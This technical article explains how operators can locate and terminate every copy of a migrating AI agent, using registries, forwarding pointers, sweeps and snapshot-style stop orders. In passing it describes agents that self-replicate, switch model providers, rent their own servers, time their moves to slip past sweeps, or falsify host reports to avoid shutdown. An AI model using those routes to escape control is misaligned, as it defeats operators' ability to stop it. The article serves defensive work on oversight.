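# Finding and stopping every running copy of an AI agent across computing clusters

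## What has to be found: agents, copies and the machines they run on

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Many copies of an agent can run at once, on one machine or on hundreds, and some agents can move between machines or start more copies of themselves. The operator, the organisation that launched the agent, may want to stop every copy because the agent is doing damage, somebody has stolen its passwords, or the work is done and the bill keeps growing. This is easy when the agent runs on one nearby machine, but hard when nobody is certain where all the copies are and some of the machines do not respond.

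The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s researchers built "mobile agents", programs that carried their code and data from one computer to the next to search databases or buy a flight ticket, and they soon had to work out how a user could end one running somewhere in the network. *A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems* (Baumann, 1997) distinguishes two ways. In active termination, the operator finds the agent and orders the machine it runs on to end it. In passive termination, the operator withholds something the agent must renew, and the machine ends the agent without anyone searching for it. Both ways require the operator to know what counts as the agent, which is not obvious for an AI agent.

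### Hosts, clusters and the ways they fail

A host is a physical or virtual machine on which an agent can run. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. Distributed-systems papers also call a host a node. Baumann places several "locations" on one node, each with its own services and prices, but the host is the useful level for stopping an agent because the host's operating system ends processes.

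A cluster is a group of hosts managed by one scheduler, the program that assigns work to them. Operators of large clusters seldom choose hosts by hand. They set the scheduler to keep, say, four instances of a program running, and it places them on hosts with free memory and processor time. Schedulers also commonly replace instances that die. If someone kills one by hand, a new one may appear on another host seconds later because the target is still four. Operators therefore have to lower the target before they start killing instances.

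Most programs on a cluster run in containers. A container holds a program and the files it needs, isolated from everything else on the host machine. The cluster starts each container from a container image, a file it keeps in a shared store called a registry, and it can start any number of containers from the same image.

Hosts can get information about each other only through messages, which take time to arrive. The delay is usually under a millisecond inside a data centre and may be a few hundred milliseconds between continents, but ordinary networks guarantee no upper limit. A congested link or an overloaded receiver can delay a message for seconds or much longer. Any report of an agent's location therefore gives its location at an earlier time.

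A host crashes when it loses power or its operating system fails, and everything in its memory is lost. The disk usually survives, so a start-up script may launch the same programs when the host restarts. In a partition, the hosts keep running but the network breaks, splitting them into groups that cannot exchange messages. An agent cut off from the operator by a partition continues its task. The operator cannot tell a crashed host from a partitioned one because neither answers messages, and both are called unreachable. Baumann listed crashes and partitions among the faults for which any termination protocol must have a defined behaviour.

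### The parts of an agent

An AI agent has four parts. The model weights are the numbers produced by training, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model responds to text. The surrounding code sends text to the model, reads the chosen action from its output, carries out that action with a tool, and sends the result back to the model. The saved state includes the agent's instructions, its memory of earlier work and its list of open tasks. The credentials are the passwords, access keys and payment details the agent uses on other systems.

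These parts differ enormously in size, which affects how fast an agent can spread. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay about agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, estimates that the files that make one agent unique come to about 50 kilobytes of text, or perhaps a megabyte with its history. Anyone can download the rest of the code. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, uploading the megabyte of text takes about a second, and uploading the terabyte takes a little over nine days. Inside a data centre, at 10 gigabits per second, transferring the terabyte takes about 13 minutes.

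An agent's parts can also run in different places. Many agents call a hosted model. The surrounding code runs on some host and, for each decision, sends a request to the servers of the company that runs the model. The weights never leave those servers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world, so the model side has no fixed location either. If the company withdraws the model or blocks the account, every copy that depends on that model or account stops making decisions, even if nobody knows where the copies are.

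Withdrawing the hosted model leaves the surrounding code running on its host, where it may keep retrying, and does not stop commands the agent has already launched. More seriously, *Personality Self-Replicators* observes that such an agent can switch to any other model or provider. Withdrawal therefore stops the agent completely only if neither its code nor its credentials give it access to another model.

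Other agents carry their weights with them and run the model on the hosts they occupy. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes malicious software that would bring its weights along or download them again from a public hub, and notes that there is no central point at which to shut it off. Such an agent needs hosts with enough memory for the model, and it has to move large files across networks that may be monitored. By contrast, a 50-kilobyte agent that sends requests to a model company looks like any other web application from the outside.

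Revoking credentials is another way to stop agents of both sorts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into levels of independence. At the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and ending the process or revoking the credentials halts the agent. At the third level, the agent rents new servers itself and passes its keys, policies and memory to new instances, so ending any one process does not end the lineage. Revocation also works only on credentials that someone has the power to cancel. An operator can cancel a key that it issued, but not the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds that key controls the money.

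### What counts as a copy

A copy is one running instance of the agent on one host. An instance is running if its process exists and the host's operating system will give it processor time as soon as it has something to do, so an agent that sleeps until a timer goes off or a message comes in is running. If the agent calls a hosted model, the copy is on the host that runs the surrounding code, not on the model company's servers.

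A stored copy is a set of weights, a container image or saved state that is not running but from which a person or program can start a copy. It need not be complete, since 50 kilobytes of saved state is enough when the code is public and the model can be rented.

Under these definitions, "all copies stopped" means that no host has a running instance at a given moment. Stored copies may still exist, and a new instance may start later. An operator who wants the agent gone for good also needs to establish that nothing is left that will start another.

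The operator has to count processes on hosts rather than agent identifiers, because copies of an agent can share an identifier. Baumann's mobile agents each had a globally unique identifier, which the system assigned at creation and which stayed the same wherever the agent went. This worked because an agent that moved took its code and state along and was then in one place only. AI agents are easier to duplicate. Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that if an agent's directory is copied to two servers, both contain the same identifier.

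**A migration caught halfway.** Zhao and Zhao set out a careful procedure for moving an agent:

1. The source host stops taking new work, and a counter goes up so that cooperating software rejects anything issued under the old number.
2. The source saves a checkpoint of identity, memory and pending work.
3. The software checks that the checkpoint is sound and that the target host can do what the agent needs.
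4. The target connects its own credentials and services.
5. The target loads the saved state.
6. After a last round of checks the target takes a new counter value and resumes the tasks.

At step 4, both hosts hold the agent. The source has a copy for as long as its process is alive, even if that process is refusing work, and the target has a stored copy. An operator who kills only the source process misses the stored checkpoint, which another program may be about to start. Zhao and Zhao's software lets an operator reopen the source after deciding that the target is inactive, but it does not query the target to check, so a wrong decision leaves two copies. In their tests, all 14 installations that had handed an agent over refused to run it afterwards, which is reassuring about software that follows the procedure. An operator can therefore count a half-finished migration under "all copies stopped"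 only after treating both hosts as occupied and cancelling the migration itself.

The process in a **paused container** is still in memory, with its files open and its keys loaded, but the operating system gives it no processor time until someone lifts the pause. It is therefore a stored copy, and "all copies stopped" is true of it only in a weak sense, because one command resumes it where it left off. Operators may have good reason to pause an agent instead of killing it, since killing it destroys the contents of its memory, which investigators may want. But then somebody has to control who can lift the pause.

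A scheduled job can restart an agent after every running copy has been stopped. Suppose no host is running the agent at midnight, but its image is still in the registry and the scheduler has an entry to start it at six. A check of every host would correctly find that all copies had stopped, but it would not cover the scheduled job, which would start a new copy at six. Deleting the entry is a separate step, and so is finding other triggers, such as restart rules, start-up scripts, or a task in another agent's list to launch this one.

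A **fine-tuned derivative** is an existing model that has been trained a little further on new examples. Its weights differ from the original's, so a search that compares file fingerprints will miss it. Operators also can't require an exact match, because agents change in ordinary use. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, separates five layers at which a persistent agent can change (pretraining, post-training alignment, self-narrative, memory and weight-level adaptation). An agent that has worked for a month will probably differ from its launch version in memory at least. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, and find that no appeal to continuity settles how much change is too much.

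The reason for stopping an agent gives the operator a better test of whether to stop a derivative too. If the agent is dangerous because of something it learned in training, the derivative may well have inherited the fault and belongs on the list. If somebody has stolen the agent's keys, a derivative that never held them can keep running. By default, "all copies stopped" does not cover derivatives, so an operator who wants them included has to name them.

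Sources disagree on whether an agent stays the same agent when its instructions and memory are copied to a different model. Zhao and Zhao say it does, because an agent persists through its identity record, memory and code, while the model is replaceable. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and its identity, memory and record of 22 past tasks were unchanged. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses a contrary definition, which models were trained to apply to themselves. Under this definition, the weights are the agent's core, its tools and memory also belong to it, and the host is peripheral. The agent ends when the weights no longer exist anywhere, and the same memory on a different model is a different agent.

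A third work, *persona self replication experiment*, reports that after a persona was moved onto Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, the original had a hard time telling the result from itself. This is weak evidence that the two are the same, since a model's judgment of a piece of text is a poor measure of how another model will behave over weeks of work. Zhao and Zhao do not claim behavioural equivalence for their own migrations. Even without equivalence, a process with the old instructions, task list and working keys will try to finish the old job, perhaps less competently, so it is safest for the operator to count it as a copy. Searching for the old weights would not find it, and blocking the account with the old model company would not stop it.

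The words "on one host" don't fit a model split across several machines. Anthropic's researchers ran a single model spread over 15 cheap Android TV boxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. If an agent ran on that model, counting by host might give 15 copies when there was one instance in 15 pieces. The sensible convention is to assign the copy to the host that runs the surrounding code and list the other 14 as machines that hold part of a stored copy.

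The operator has to decide what counts as a copy before the count begins. A program that checks hosts must look for something definite, whether a process started from a certain image, a weights file, a set of memory files or the use of a certain key, and each choice implies an answer to the hard cases above. If the operator changes the definition afterwards, the first search is of little use, because the agent may have moved in the meantime. Without a settled definition, people who have worked through the night and found 11 of 12 copies will also be tempted to decide that the twelfth does not count as a copy.

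The right unit also depends on the purpose of the count. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that spawns 17 instances of itself to fix a home network, and ask whether that makes one agent or many. They are lawyers and a philosopher looking for something the law can hold responsible, so they count bundles of coherent goals. An operator can't work out from goals which host to contact. A usable scope for a stop would cover every process started from a given image or a later version of it, every process using any of the listed keys, every host that holds the agent's memory files, every scheduled start of any of these, and specific derivatives identified by name.

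### Hosts that enforce the operator's rules and hosts that do not

A cooperative host enforces the operator's rules. It reports truthfully what it is running, stops a process when ordered to, and refuses to run an agent whose permission has lapsed. A host may be uncooperative because it belongs to a stranger who does not know the agent is there, or to somebody who wants the agent to keep running. The operator's own host can also be uncooperative if the agent has gained administrator rights on it and can falsify what it reports.

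Cooperation in this sense is a property of the host, not the agent. An operating system can end a process no matter what the process was about to do, so even an agent that resists shutdown can be stopped on a cooperative host, unless it has taken over the host.

Nearly all the orderly methods assume cooperative hosts. Baumann's passive termination needs each host to track an agent's use of its allowance and remove the agent when the allowance runs out. Zhao and Zhao assume that participating software honours the authority records, and their guarantee does not cover a detached or malicious copy with working credentials of its own. For such a copy, they name measures that act elsewhere, such as revoking the credentials or having outside services reject its requests. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes a real case, in which OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging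 Face's servers in July 2026.

Unreachable hosts and uncooperative hosts are easy to confuse, but they require different methods. A host behind a broken network link may still be cooperative. If the operator gave it a rule in advance, such as to end the agent at noon unless told otherwise, it will apply that rule without any contact. An uncooperative host, such as a stranger's machine, may answer every message promptly but never stop the agent.

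### Twelve copies on 1,000 hosts

All the methods that follow are applied to the same example. An operator has 1,000 hosts in three clusters, each with its own scheduler and registry. Twelve copies of one agent are running in containers on these hosts, and they can migrate between hosts, within or across clusters. The operator has a record of where each copy was last seen, some minutes old and some older. To stop all 12, the operator contacts every host, and 960 answer. The other 40 are unreachable, and the operator does not yet know whether they have crashed or are still running behind a network partition. All 1,000 hosts are assumed to be cooperative, except where a later variation changes this.

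The figure of 12 includes only running copies. Each of the three registries also holds an image of the agent, so there are at least three stored copies, not counting any backups.

Suppose the operator now finds 12 copies on the 960 hosts that answered. If no copy could have started since the count of 12, and the search did not count a moving copy twice, the 40 hosts that did not answer hold none. If the operator finds only 11, the twelfth may be on one of those 40 hosts, or it may have finished its work and exited. It may also have moved during the search, from a host the operator had not yet checked to one it had already checked.

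## Location records and how they go out of date

The operator in the example starts with 12 location records, each giving the host on which a copy is running. If all 12 are correct, the operator can stop every copy by contacting 12 hosts. Without records, the operator may have to contact all 1,000 hosts. A record is stale if it was correct when written but the copy has since moved.

### How quickly a record goes stale

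Suppose a copy moves at random moments, m times an hour on average, and reports its host every T hours. The record is right immediately after a report. It is still right t hours later if the copy has not moved in the meantime, and for random moves the chance of that is e^(−mt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this chance over the whole interval between two reports gives the fraction of the time for which the record is right:

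(1 − e^(−mT)) / (mT)

If a copy moves once every two hours and reports hourly, then m is 0.5, T is 1, and the record is right 79 per cent of the time. If the 12 copies report independently of each other, the chance that all 12 records are right at once is 0.79 to the power of 12, or about 6 per cent. On average, two or three of the records are wrong, so an operator who sends stop orders to the 12 recorded hosts will usually miss at least one copy.

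Copies could report more often. If each copy reported every two minutes, all 12 records would be right about 90 per cent of the time, but the copies would send a total of 360 reports an hour. It would also help if all the copies reported at the same moment, even just once an hour, because the operator could then choose to act soon after a report. One minute after a joint report, the chance that all 12 records are still right is about 90 per cent.

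Reporting each move when it happens requires fewer messages. Twelve copies that each move every two hours make only six moves an hour, and each record is wrong only while the report is in transit. But if a report is lost, the record stays wrong until the copy moves again, which takes two hours on average. It therefore makes sense to send regular reports as well, to correct any errors.

The formula assumes that moves are random, which may be too optimistic. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied the similar problem of keeping a local copy of someone else's data up to date, and checked their analysis on data from 270 websites over more than four months. Websites do not change their pages because someone is copying them, but an agent might well move because its host has become busy or because it has noticed a search. Its moves would then cluster when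 the operator most needs the records. The formula also ignores that a copy might return to its recorded host, but this hardly matters with 1,000 hosts.

### Central registries and home hosts

More complete location records make lookups easier but require more updates when an agent moves. *Concurrent online tracking of mobile users* (Awerbuch and Peleg, 1991) describes the two extremes. If every host keeps a full directory, a lookup takes almost no work, but each move in the example requires updates on 1,000 hosts. If no host keeps records, moves require no updates, but each lookup has to search the whole network. Practical methods fall between these extremes.

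A central registry is one database that records the current host of every copy. When a copy moves, a host sends the registry an update and waits for an acknowledgement. To find the copy, the operator sends the registry a query and receives an answer. Each operation therefore takes two messages, according to *A Comparison of Mechanisms for Locating Mobile Agents* (Baumann, 1999).

When a copy moves to a new host, the update to the registry can go out before the copy leaves the old host or after it arrives at the new one. The registry then briefly lists a host the copy has not reached yet, in the first case, or one it has already left, in the second. A stop order that an operator sends during either gap will go to the wrong host.

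Waiting for the acknowledgement also delays the copy. If the registry is down, the copy must either stay where it is or move without a record. Baumann considers the delay a drawback of registries because he wanted agents to roam freely. But it is probably an advantage for an operator who may have to stop the agent, because on cooperative hosts, a copy that waits for the registry to confirm the update before moving cannot end up somewhere unrecorded.

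When the registry's host fails, the operator loses access to all 12 records, while the copies keep running. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the registry on several hosts, though every update then has to reach more than one of them. Even with a single registry, a lookup depends on only four parts: the registry's host, the copy's host and a network connection to each. Suppose each part fails once every 50 hours on average and takes half an hour to repair, which is pessimistic for a server today. Baumann calculates that the operator can then find and contact the copy 96 per cent of the time.

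A home host keeps the records for only some of the copies, usually those that started there. In Baumann's systems, an agent's identifier shows where it was created, so anyone who has it can work out which host to ask. This takes as many messages as a central registry, but the load is spread over many machines, and the failure of one home host hides only the copies that belong to it. These advantages are lost if the operator launched all 12 copies from the same host, which is quite likely, because that host then acts as a central registry. Messages between a copy and an operator in the same building may also have to go through a home host on another continent.

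### Forwarding pointers

A forwarding pointer is a note on a host that gives the next host to which a departed copy went. If every host a copy leaves keeps such a note, the notes form a chain from the copy's first host to its present one. Baumann calls this the path concept. It works as follows:

1. When a copy leaves, its old host stores the copy's identifier and destination.
2. To find the copy, the operator sends a request to the host where the copy started.
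3. That host checks whether the copy is running there. If not, it looks for a pointer and passes the request to the next host.
4. Each host does the same until the request reaches the copy's present host, which replies directly to the operator.

A move requires no messages, because the old host only records it locally. Lookups take more messages as the chain grows, since the request has to pass through every host on it.

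A single unreachable host on the chain also stops the request. If a chain has k pointers, each on a different host, and each host is independently up with probability a, the chain works with probability a^k. In the example, 960 of 1,000 hosts answer, so a is 0.96. A chain of five pointers then works 82 per cent of the time, a chain of ten 66 per cent, and a chain of 17 only half the time. A copy that moves every two hours leaves 17 pointers behind in 34 hours.

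The hosts in a real cluster do not fail independently. If all 40 unreachable hosts are behind one broken switch, this method cannot find a copy that passed through any of them until somebody fixes the switch, though the chain of a copy that never ran on them is intact. The pointers may survive, because a partition only makes them unreachable and a host that stores them on disk still has them after a crash, but that does not help an operator who needs to stop the copy before the repair.

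For a path of 50 hosts, with the failure and repair times given above, Baumann calculates that a lookup works 50 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a registry. Making every component last twice as long between failures raises the path's figure to only 66 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is, if anything, too high, because Baumann's formula in effect assumes that nothing else breaks while one component is under repair. The path needs 50 hosts and 51 connections. If all 101 components fail and recover independently, and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole path works about 37 per cent of the time.

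Emerald, an experimental programming system of the 1980s, let data and running code move between machines. Each pointer to an object had a counter that went up by one every time the object moved, so if two hosts held conflicting pointers, the one with the higher counter was more recent (Jul, Levy and colleagues, 1988, *Fine-Grained Mobility in the Emerald System*). When an object moved from host A to host B, only A and B updated their pointers. If host C later sent a request to A, A forwarded it to B, and B's reply included the new address, so C's next request went straight to B.

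Jul and colleagues considered notifying every host that had a reference to the object, but decided against it. The notices would have added work to each move, and hosts would still have needed pointers until the notices arrived. When a host on the chain is unreachable or has no newer address, Emerald asks every host, which is a form of sweep.

The counter would also help an operator who has collected conflicting records from several logs, as long as each identifier belongs to only one copy. Suppose somebody duplicates an agent and its identifier when its counter is at seven. Both copies then count up from seven as they move. If one record shows nine and another shows eight, the second may be an old record of the same copy or a current record of the other one. An operator who keeps only the record with the higher counter could discard the only record of a running copy.

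Emerald's method goes back to *Decentralized object finding using forwarding address* (Fowler, 1985), which analysed how much work a lookup takes when each host keeps only pointers. For two simple protocols, the average work per lookup grows with the square root of N, the number of different hosts the object has visited. For a protocol with path compression, in which each lookup also shortens the chain for later ones, even the worst case grows only with the logarithm of N. For an object that has visited 1,000 hosts, these figures are roughly 32 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

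This overhead falls as lookups become more frequent relative to moves. An operator who searches for an agent only in an emergency must follow the full chain, because no earlier lookup has shortened it. The operator can avoid this by looking up every copy regularly, even when there is no need to contact it. In Baumann's version, the home host stores the address that the lookup returned, and a message travels along the old chain deleting the pointers. Baumann's shadow protocol, developed to overcome the weakness of long paths, refreshes the pointers each time an agent renews its permission to run.

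Fowler also describes pointers that lead to several hosts, for objects spread over more than one machine. Similar pointers would suit an agent that starts new copies. When a copy launches another one elsewhere, its host could add a second destination, and the chain of pointers would become a tree. A host that records only departures would miss the new copy, since the original never left.

### Hierarchical directories

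Awerbuch and Peleg wanted short moves and nearby lookups to take little work. They compare a short move to a guest changing rooms in a hotel, when telling the hotel's operator is enough and updating telephone directories across the country would be wasteful. Their method uses several levels of directories. The first serves searchers within distance 2 of the moving user, the next those within distance 4, then 8, and so on until one level covers the whole network.

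Each directory is spread over many hosts. At every level, a host reports the users it is hosting to a fixed set of hosts, its write set, and a searching host queries another fixed set, its read set. Awerbuch and Peleg choose the sets so that the searcher's read set and the write set of the user's host share at least one host if the searcher and user are within that level's distance. When a user moves a distance d, only about the lowest log₂ d levels receive the new address. By design, the higher levels keep the old address, and the old host keeps a forwarding pointer.

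A simplified version for the example would have a directory for each rack of hosts, one for each cluster, and a top directory for all three clusters. If a copy moves to another rack in the same cluster, the hosts update the rack and cluster directories, but the top directory still lists the old host. An operator searching from the same cluster gets the right address at once, while one searching from another cluster gets the old address from the top directory and has to follow the pointer from the old host.

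If the old host then fails, the operator in the other cluster cannot find the copy, while the one in the same cluster still can. An operator who uses such directories should therefore send a query from inside each cluster before concluding that a copy is missing. Losing a host that stores directory entries is less of a problem if other hosts hold the same entries, or if a higher level still leads to the copy. Awerbuch and Peleg's network model has no failed hosts, so their guarantees about the amount of communication do not cover these cases.

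Those guarantees compare the communication each operation needs with what it would need if everyone's location were already known. Over any sequence of moves and lookups in a network of n hosts, lookups need more communication by a factor of at most the order of (log n)². For moves, the factor is of the order of δ log n + δ²/log n, where δ is roughly the logarithm of the network's diameter, the greatest distance between two hosts. For 1,000 hosts, (log n)² is about 100, so these bounds guarantee little at the size of the example. The method suits a worldwide telephone network better than three clusters, especially since the hosts inside a data centre are all about equally close together.

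The table sets the methods side by side. The message counts for all except the hierarchical directory are Baumann's.

| Method | Cost of a move | Cost of a lookup | What one failed host destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | 2 messages | 2 messages | All records, if it is the registry's only host |
| Home host | 2 messages | 2 messages | The records of the copies that belong to it |
| Forwarding pointers | None | n + 1 messages for n pointers | Every chain that runs through it |
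| Hierarchical directory | Updates at the lower levels, more for a longer move | Queries level by level, then any pointers | Its share of the entries, and distant searchers' way to copies that left it |
| No records | None | 1,000 messages on average if the operator asks the hosts one at a time, up to 2,000 if all at once | No records, but the operator cannot check that host |

Baumann concludes that searching without records is unusable in practice and that other methods should replace registries where possible. He assumed a system about as large as the internet and agents that moved nearly 50 times in six minutes. The 12 copies in the example make six moves an hour in total, so a registry would handle 12 update messages an hour. Even 2,000 messages are a trivial load for a cluster. At this scale, message counts are a poor reason to avoid using a registry or occasionally checking every host.

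### Is a chain of pointers faster than a server?

*Forwarders vs. Centralized Server* (Alouf, Huet and Nain, 2002) compares how long forwarding pointers and a central server take to get a message to a moving program, using ProActive, a Java library that supports both. With either method, the sender first tries the last address it has. If the program has moved, forwarding pointers pass the message from one address to the next until it reaches the program, which sends its new address back to the sender. With a server, the first attempt fails, so the sender asks the server for the current address and tries again. It may have to repeat this if the program moves in the meantime.

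They calculated the expected times with a Markov chain, a model in which a system jumps at random between states at fixed rates. They checked the results against simulations and against real runs on four machines, with one moving program and one sender. The runs used a local network of 100 megabits per second and a slower network across a city (7 megabits per second according to the text, 3.5 according to the graphs). The program moved between one and ten times a second. Measured and predicted times differed by about 11 per cent on average, but by more than a third in the worst 5 per cent of experiments.

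The server was faster on the local network, and the pointers were faster on the slower network. But the model predicts that if the program moves 35 times a second on the local network, pointers are faster only when the sender is idle for between about a nineteenth and a ninth of a second before each new message. The server handled 2,325 requests a second on the local network, and Alouf and colleagues estimate that around 80 pairs of senders and programs would have to use it at once before pointers might become faster. They tested the server with only one pair.

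In their model, a message can catch up with the program only if its average time per hop is shorter than the average time the program spends on a host plus the average time it takes to move. Otherwise the program adds pointers faster than the message can follow them, and the chain ahead of the message grows without limit. An AI agent is unlikely to outrun a message, since even 50 kilobytes of agent files are much larger than a stop order and the agent also has to start up at each new host.

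The experiment is of limited use for stopping an agent, because its programs moved thousands of times faster than the copies in the example and the comparison left out host failures. For an operator sending 12 stop orders, a lookup that still works when 40 hosts are unreachable matters much more than whether each order takes 50 milliseconds or two seconds. A registry with several replicas is much more likely to keep working in that case than a long chain of pointers. Pointers are worth keeping as a second source, because they add no work when a copy moves and may show where a copy went after its registry entry went stale.

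### What operators record today

Most cluster operators already have something close to a central registry in the scheduler's database. Kubernetes, a widely used container scheduler, stores which host it assigned each group of containers to and the last status that host reported. It assigns the host before the containers start, so this record does not depend on reports from the agent. The record also covers new copies that the agent launches through the scheduler.

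With three clusters, though, the operator has three separate databases. If a copy migrates from the first cluster to the second, one database shows a container that ended and the other shows a container that started, and the two records may not be linked. The entries describe containers and images rather than agents, so somebody has to know which images contain the agent. A copy has no entry of its own if it runs as an extra process inside another program's container, or if the agent started it by logging in to a host directly. The scheduler's database also doesn't cover processes on another company's servers, such as those that OpenAI's agents started at Hugging Face.

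*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session, an identifier that would work across companies and that others could use to get information about the instance. It proposes this partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses tying such identifiers to the person or company responsible for an agent.

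This would help a stranger who notices an agent misbehaving to find its operator. The operator needs to find the agent, and an identifier makes that possible only if somebody also keeps an up-to-date record of the agent's host. Each copy also needs its own identifier. If two copies share one, as Zhao and Zhao's agents do when somebody duplicates them, a registry with one line per identifier would show one agent where two are running.

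Any registry lists only the copies that somebody registered. A stale entry is a milder problem than a missing one, because the operator can check the recorded host, find that the copy is not there, and look further. If 12 copies are registered and a thirteenth is not, nothing in the registry reveals the thirteenth. The staleness formula does not help either, because it gives the chance that the 12 known records are right and assumes that no other copies exist.

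To find unregistered copies, the operator needs evidence from outside the registry. If the agent calls a hosted model, the model company's logs may contain requests with the agent's key from a network address that doesn't belong to any recorded host. Cloud bills may include a server that nobody remembers renting. Such traces appear only if the copy uses an account the operator can inspect. A copy that runs on one of the 1,000 hosts with its own model weights may leave no such traces, in which case the operator has to search the hosts themselves.

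## Searching every host for a copy that moves

An operator looking up one copy can stop as soon as it is found, and a stale record only means making another query. A search for all copies ends with the claim that no host has an undiscovered copy, which a single missed copy makes false. The obvious way to support that claim is a sweep, a check of every host in a given set. Because copies move, a sweep can miss one even if every check is correct. If copies stayed where they were, the operator could check the 1,000 hosts in any order and take a week to do it.

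### How a sweep misses a copy

Suppose there are only two hosts, A and B, and one copy is running on B.

1. At 12:00:00 the operator checks A and finds nothing.
2. At 12:00:01 the copy moves from B to A.
3. At 12:00:02 the operator checks B and finds nothing.

Suppose an operator checks host A and then host B. If a copy moves from B to A between the checks, each check correctly finds nothing, but the copy is still running. If the copy moves from A to B instead, the operator counts it twice.

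In the example, the 12 copies make six moves an hour between them, so an average of one move happens during a ten-minute sweep. The sweep misses a copy if it moves from an unchecked host to a checked one. When the operator has checked a fraction u of the hosts, a random move has a u(1 − u) chance of doing this, which averages one in six over the whole sweep. The sweep therefore misses at least one copy about 15 per cent of the time. If the operator checks all the hosts in parallel and finishes in two seconds, this happens only about once in 1,800 sweeps. These figures assume that the agent's moves don't depend on the sweep. An agent that can read the operator's logs could move to a host that the operator has just checked.

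Checking faster doesn't help the operator find a copy that is between hosts, whose process has ended on the old host and not yet started on the new one. This gap is short for an agent of 50 kilobytes, but moving a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes inside a data centre. At six such moves an hour, about one copy is in transit at any moment. The operator can avoid the gap if the migration software keeps the old process running after the new one starts. If the two overlap by at least five seconds and the operator checks every host within five seconds, each copy will be running on at least one host when that host is checked, though the operator may count some copies twice.

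### Recording the hosts and the links

In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport solved the general problem of recording the state of a system whose parts cannot all report at the same instant. They compare it to photographing a sky full of migrating birds when the scene is too big for one picture and the birds keep moving between shots. In their example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sender before it sends the token and the link afterwards, the combined record has two tokens. If the observer records the link before the token is sent and the sender afterwards, the record has none.

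Their method uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's ordinary work. Applied to hosts and copies, it works as follows:

1. One host records which copies it is running. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing links, before it sends anything else.
2. When another host receives its first marker, it records its own copies and records the link that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers on all its own outgoing links.
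3. The host keeps a list of what arrives on each of its other incoming links until a marker arrives there too. Everything on the list was in transit.
4. When a marker has arrived on every incoming link, the host sends its records to the operator, who adds them up.

In the two-host case, A records that it has no copy and sends a marker to B. If the copy leaves B for A before the marker arrives, B also records that it has no copy and sends its own marker to A. The copy left first, so it reaches A before B's marker, and A lists it as in transit. If the copy is still on B when A's marker arrives, B records the copy, and A ignores it if it arrives later. The total is one in both cases.

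This works only if links deliver everything in the order hosts sent it. If the agent's files travel over one connection and the marker over another, the marker may overtake a terabyte of weights, and then neither host records the copy. Chandy and Lamport also assume that every message eventually arrives and that the host that starts the process has a path to every other host.

A snapshot gives the operator a correct count, but its locations start going out of date while the operator is still collecting the records. Chandy and Lamport recommend snapshots for detecting stable properties, which remain true once they become true. "No copy is running or in transit" is not stable if a scheduler can start another copy from a stored image. It becomes stable once the operator has also removed everything that could start another copy.

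### Sending the stop order in place of the marker

A recorded location may be stale by the time the operator acts on it, so it is better to stop each copy when the marker reaches it. Murphy and Picco (2001) describe a way to do this in *Reliable Communication for Highly Mobile Agents*, and list ending unneeded agents among its uses. They first presented the method at a conference in 1999. It grew out of work by Murphy, Roman and Varghese on delivering messages to phones and laptops that move often, without tracking them.

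Two simpler methods can fail even if no host is broken. In the first, the operator sends out an order and each host passes it to all its neighbours. A copy travelling in the opposite direction can cross the order on the link and reach a host that has already passed it on, so the order misses the copy. In the second, hosts send the order to the copy's last known address, but it may never catch up with the copy, as with forwarding pointers.

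In their method, the order takes the marker's place. When a host first receives the order, it stores it, gives it to any copy it is running, and sends it on all its outgoing links. The host marks each incoming link as flushed when the order arrives on it, because any copy ahead of the order on that link must already have arrived. Until then the link stays open, and the host immediately gives the order to any copy that arrives on it. When all the incoming links are flushed, the host deletes the order. A copy that hasn't received the order can't reach a host that has deleted it without first passing through one that still stores it.

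The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- Each link delivers agents and messages in the order in which the host sent them.
- No host fails, and no link loses anything.
- A path exists between any two hosts, and in the basic version each host knows its neighbours in advance.
- Each host keeps a list of the agents it is running and can pass messages to them.
- Each agent has its own globally unique identifier.

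Hosts can satisfy the ordering assumption by putting outgoing agents and messages for the same destination in a single queue, though Murphy and Picco warn that this may require substantial changes to existing software. The identifier assumption matters less for a stop order, because the method can also address a whole group of agents.

The assumption about failures is the serious one. *Control algorithms for mobile agents* (1999) finds that distributed algorithms and mobile agents have such different failure models that the algorithms cannot be used directly. In the example, each of the 960 hosts that answer may have incoming links from the 40 that don't. A host with all 40 links would wait for 40 orders that never arrive, and would never delete its own copy of the order. Murphy and Picco suggest that hosts save their state regularly, so that a failed host can catch up with its neighbours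 after a repair, but this doesn't help the operator before the repair.

Hosts can keep a stop order indefinitely without harm, because it is a single message of a few hundred bytes. Murphy and Picco reject having every host store a message until delivery is complete, because hosts might have to keep messages indefinitely. That objection is reasonable for ordinary messages but weak for a stop order. If every host keeps the order and applies it to any copy that arrives or starts there, the links between hosts don't have to deliver messages in the sequence they were sent. A copy in transit will arrive on a host that has the order or will get it soon. The method still fails on hosts that never receive the order and on hosts that cannot recognise the copy.

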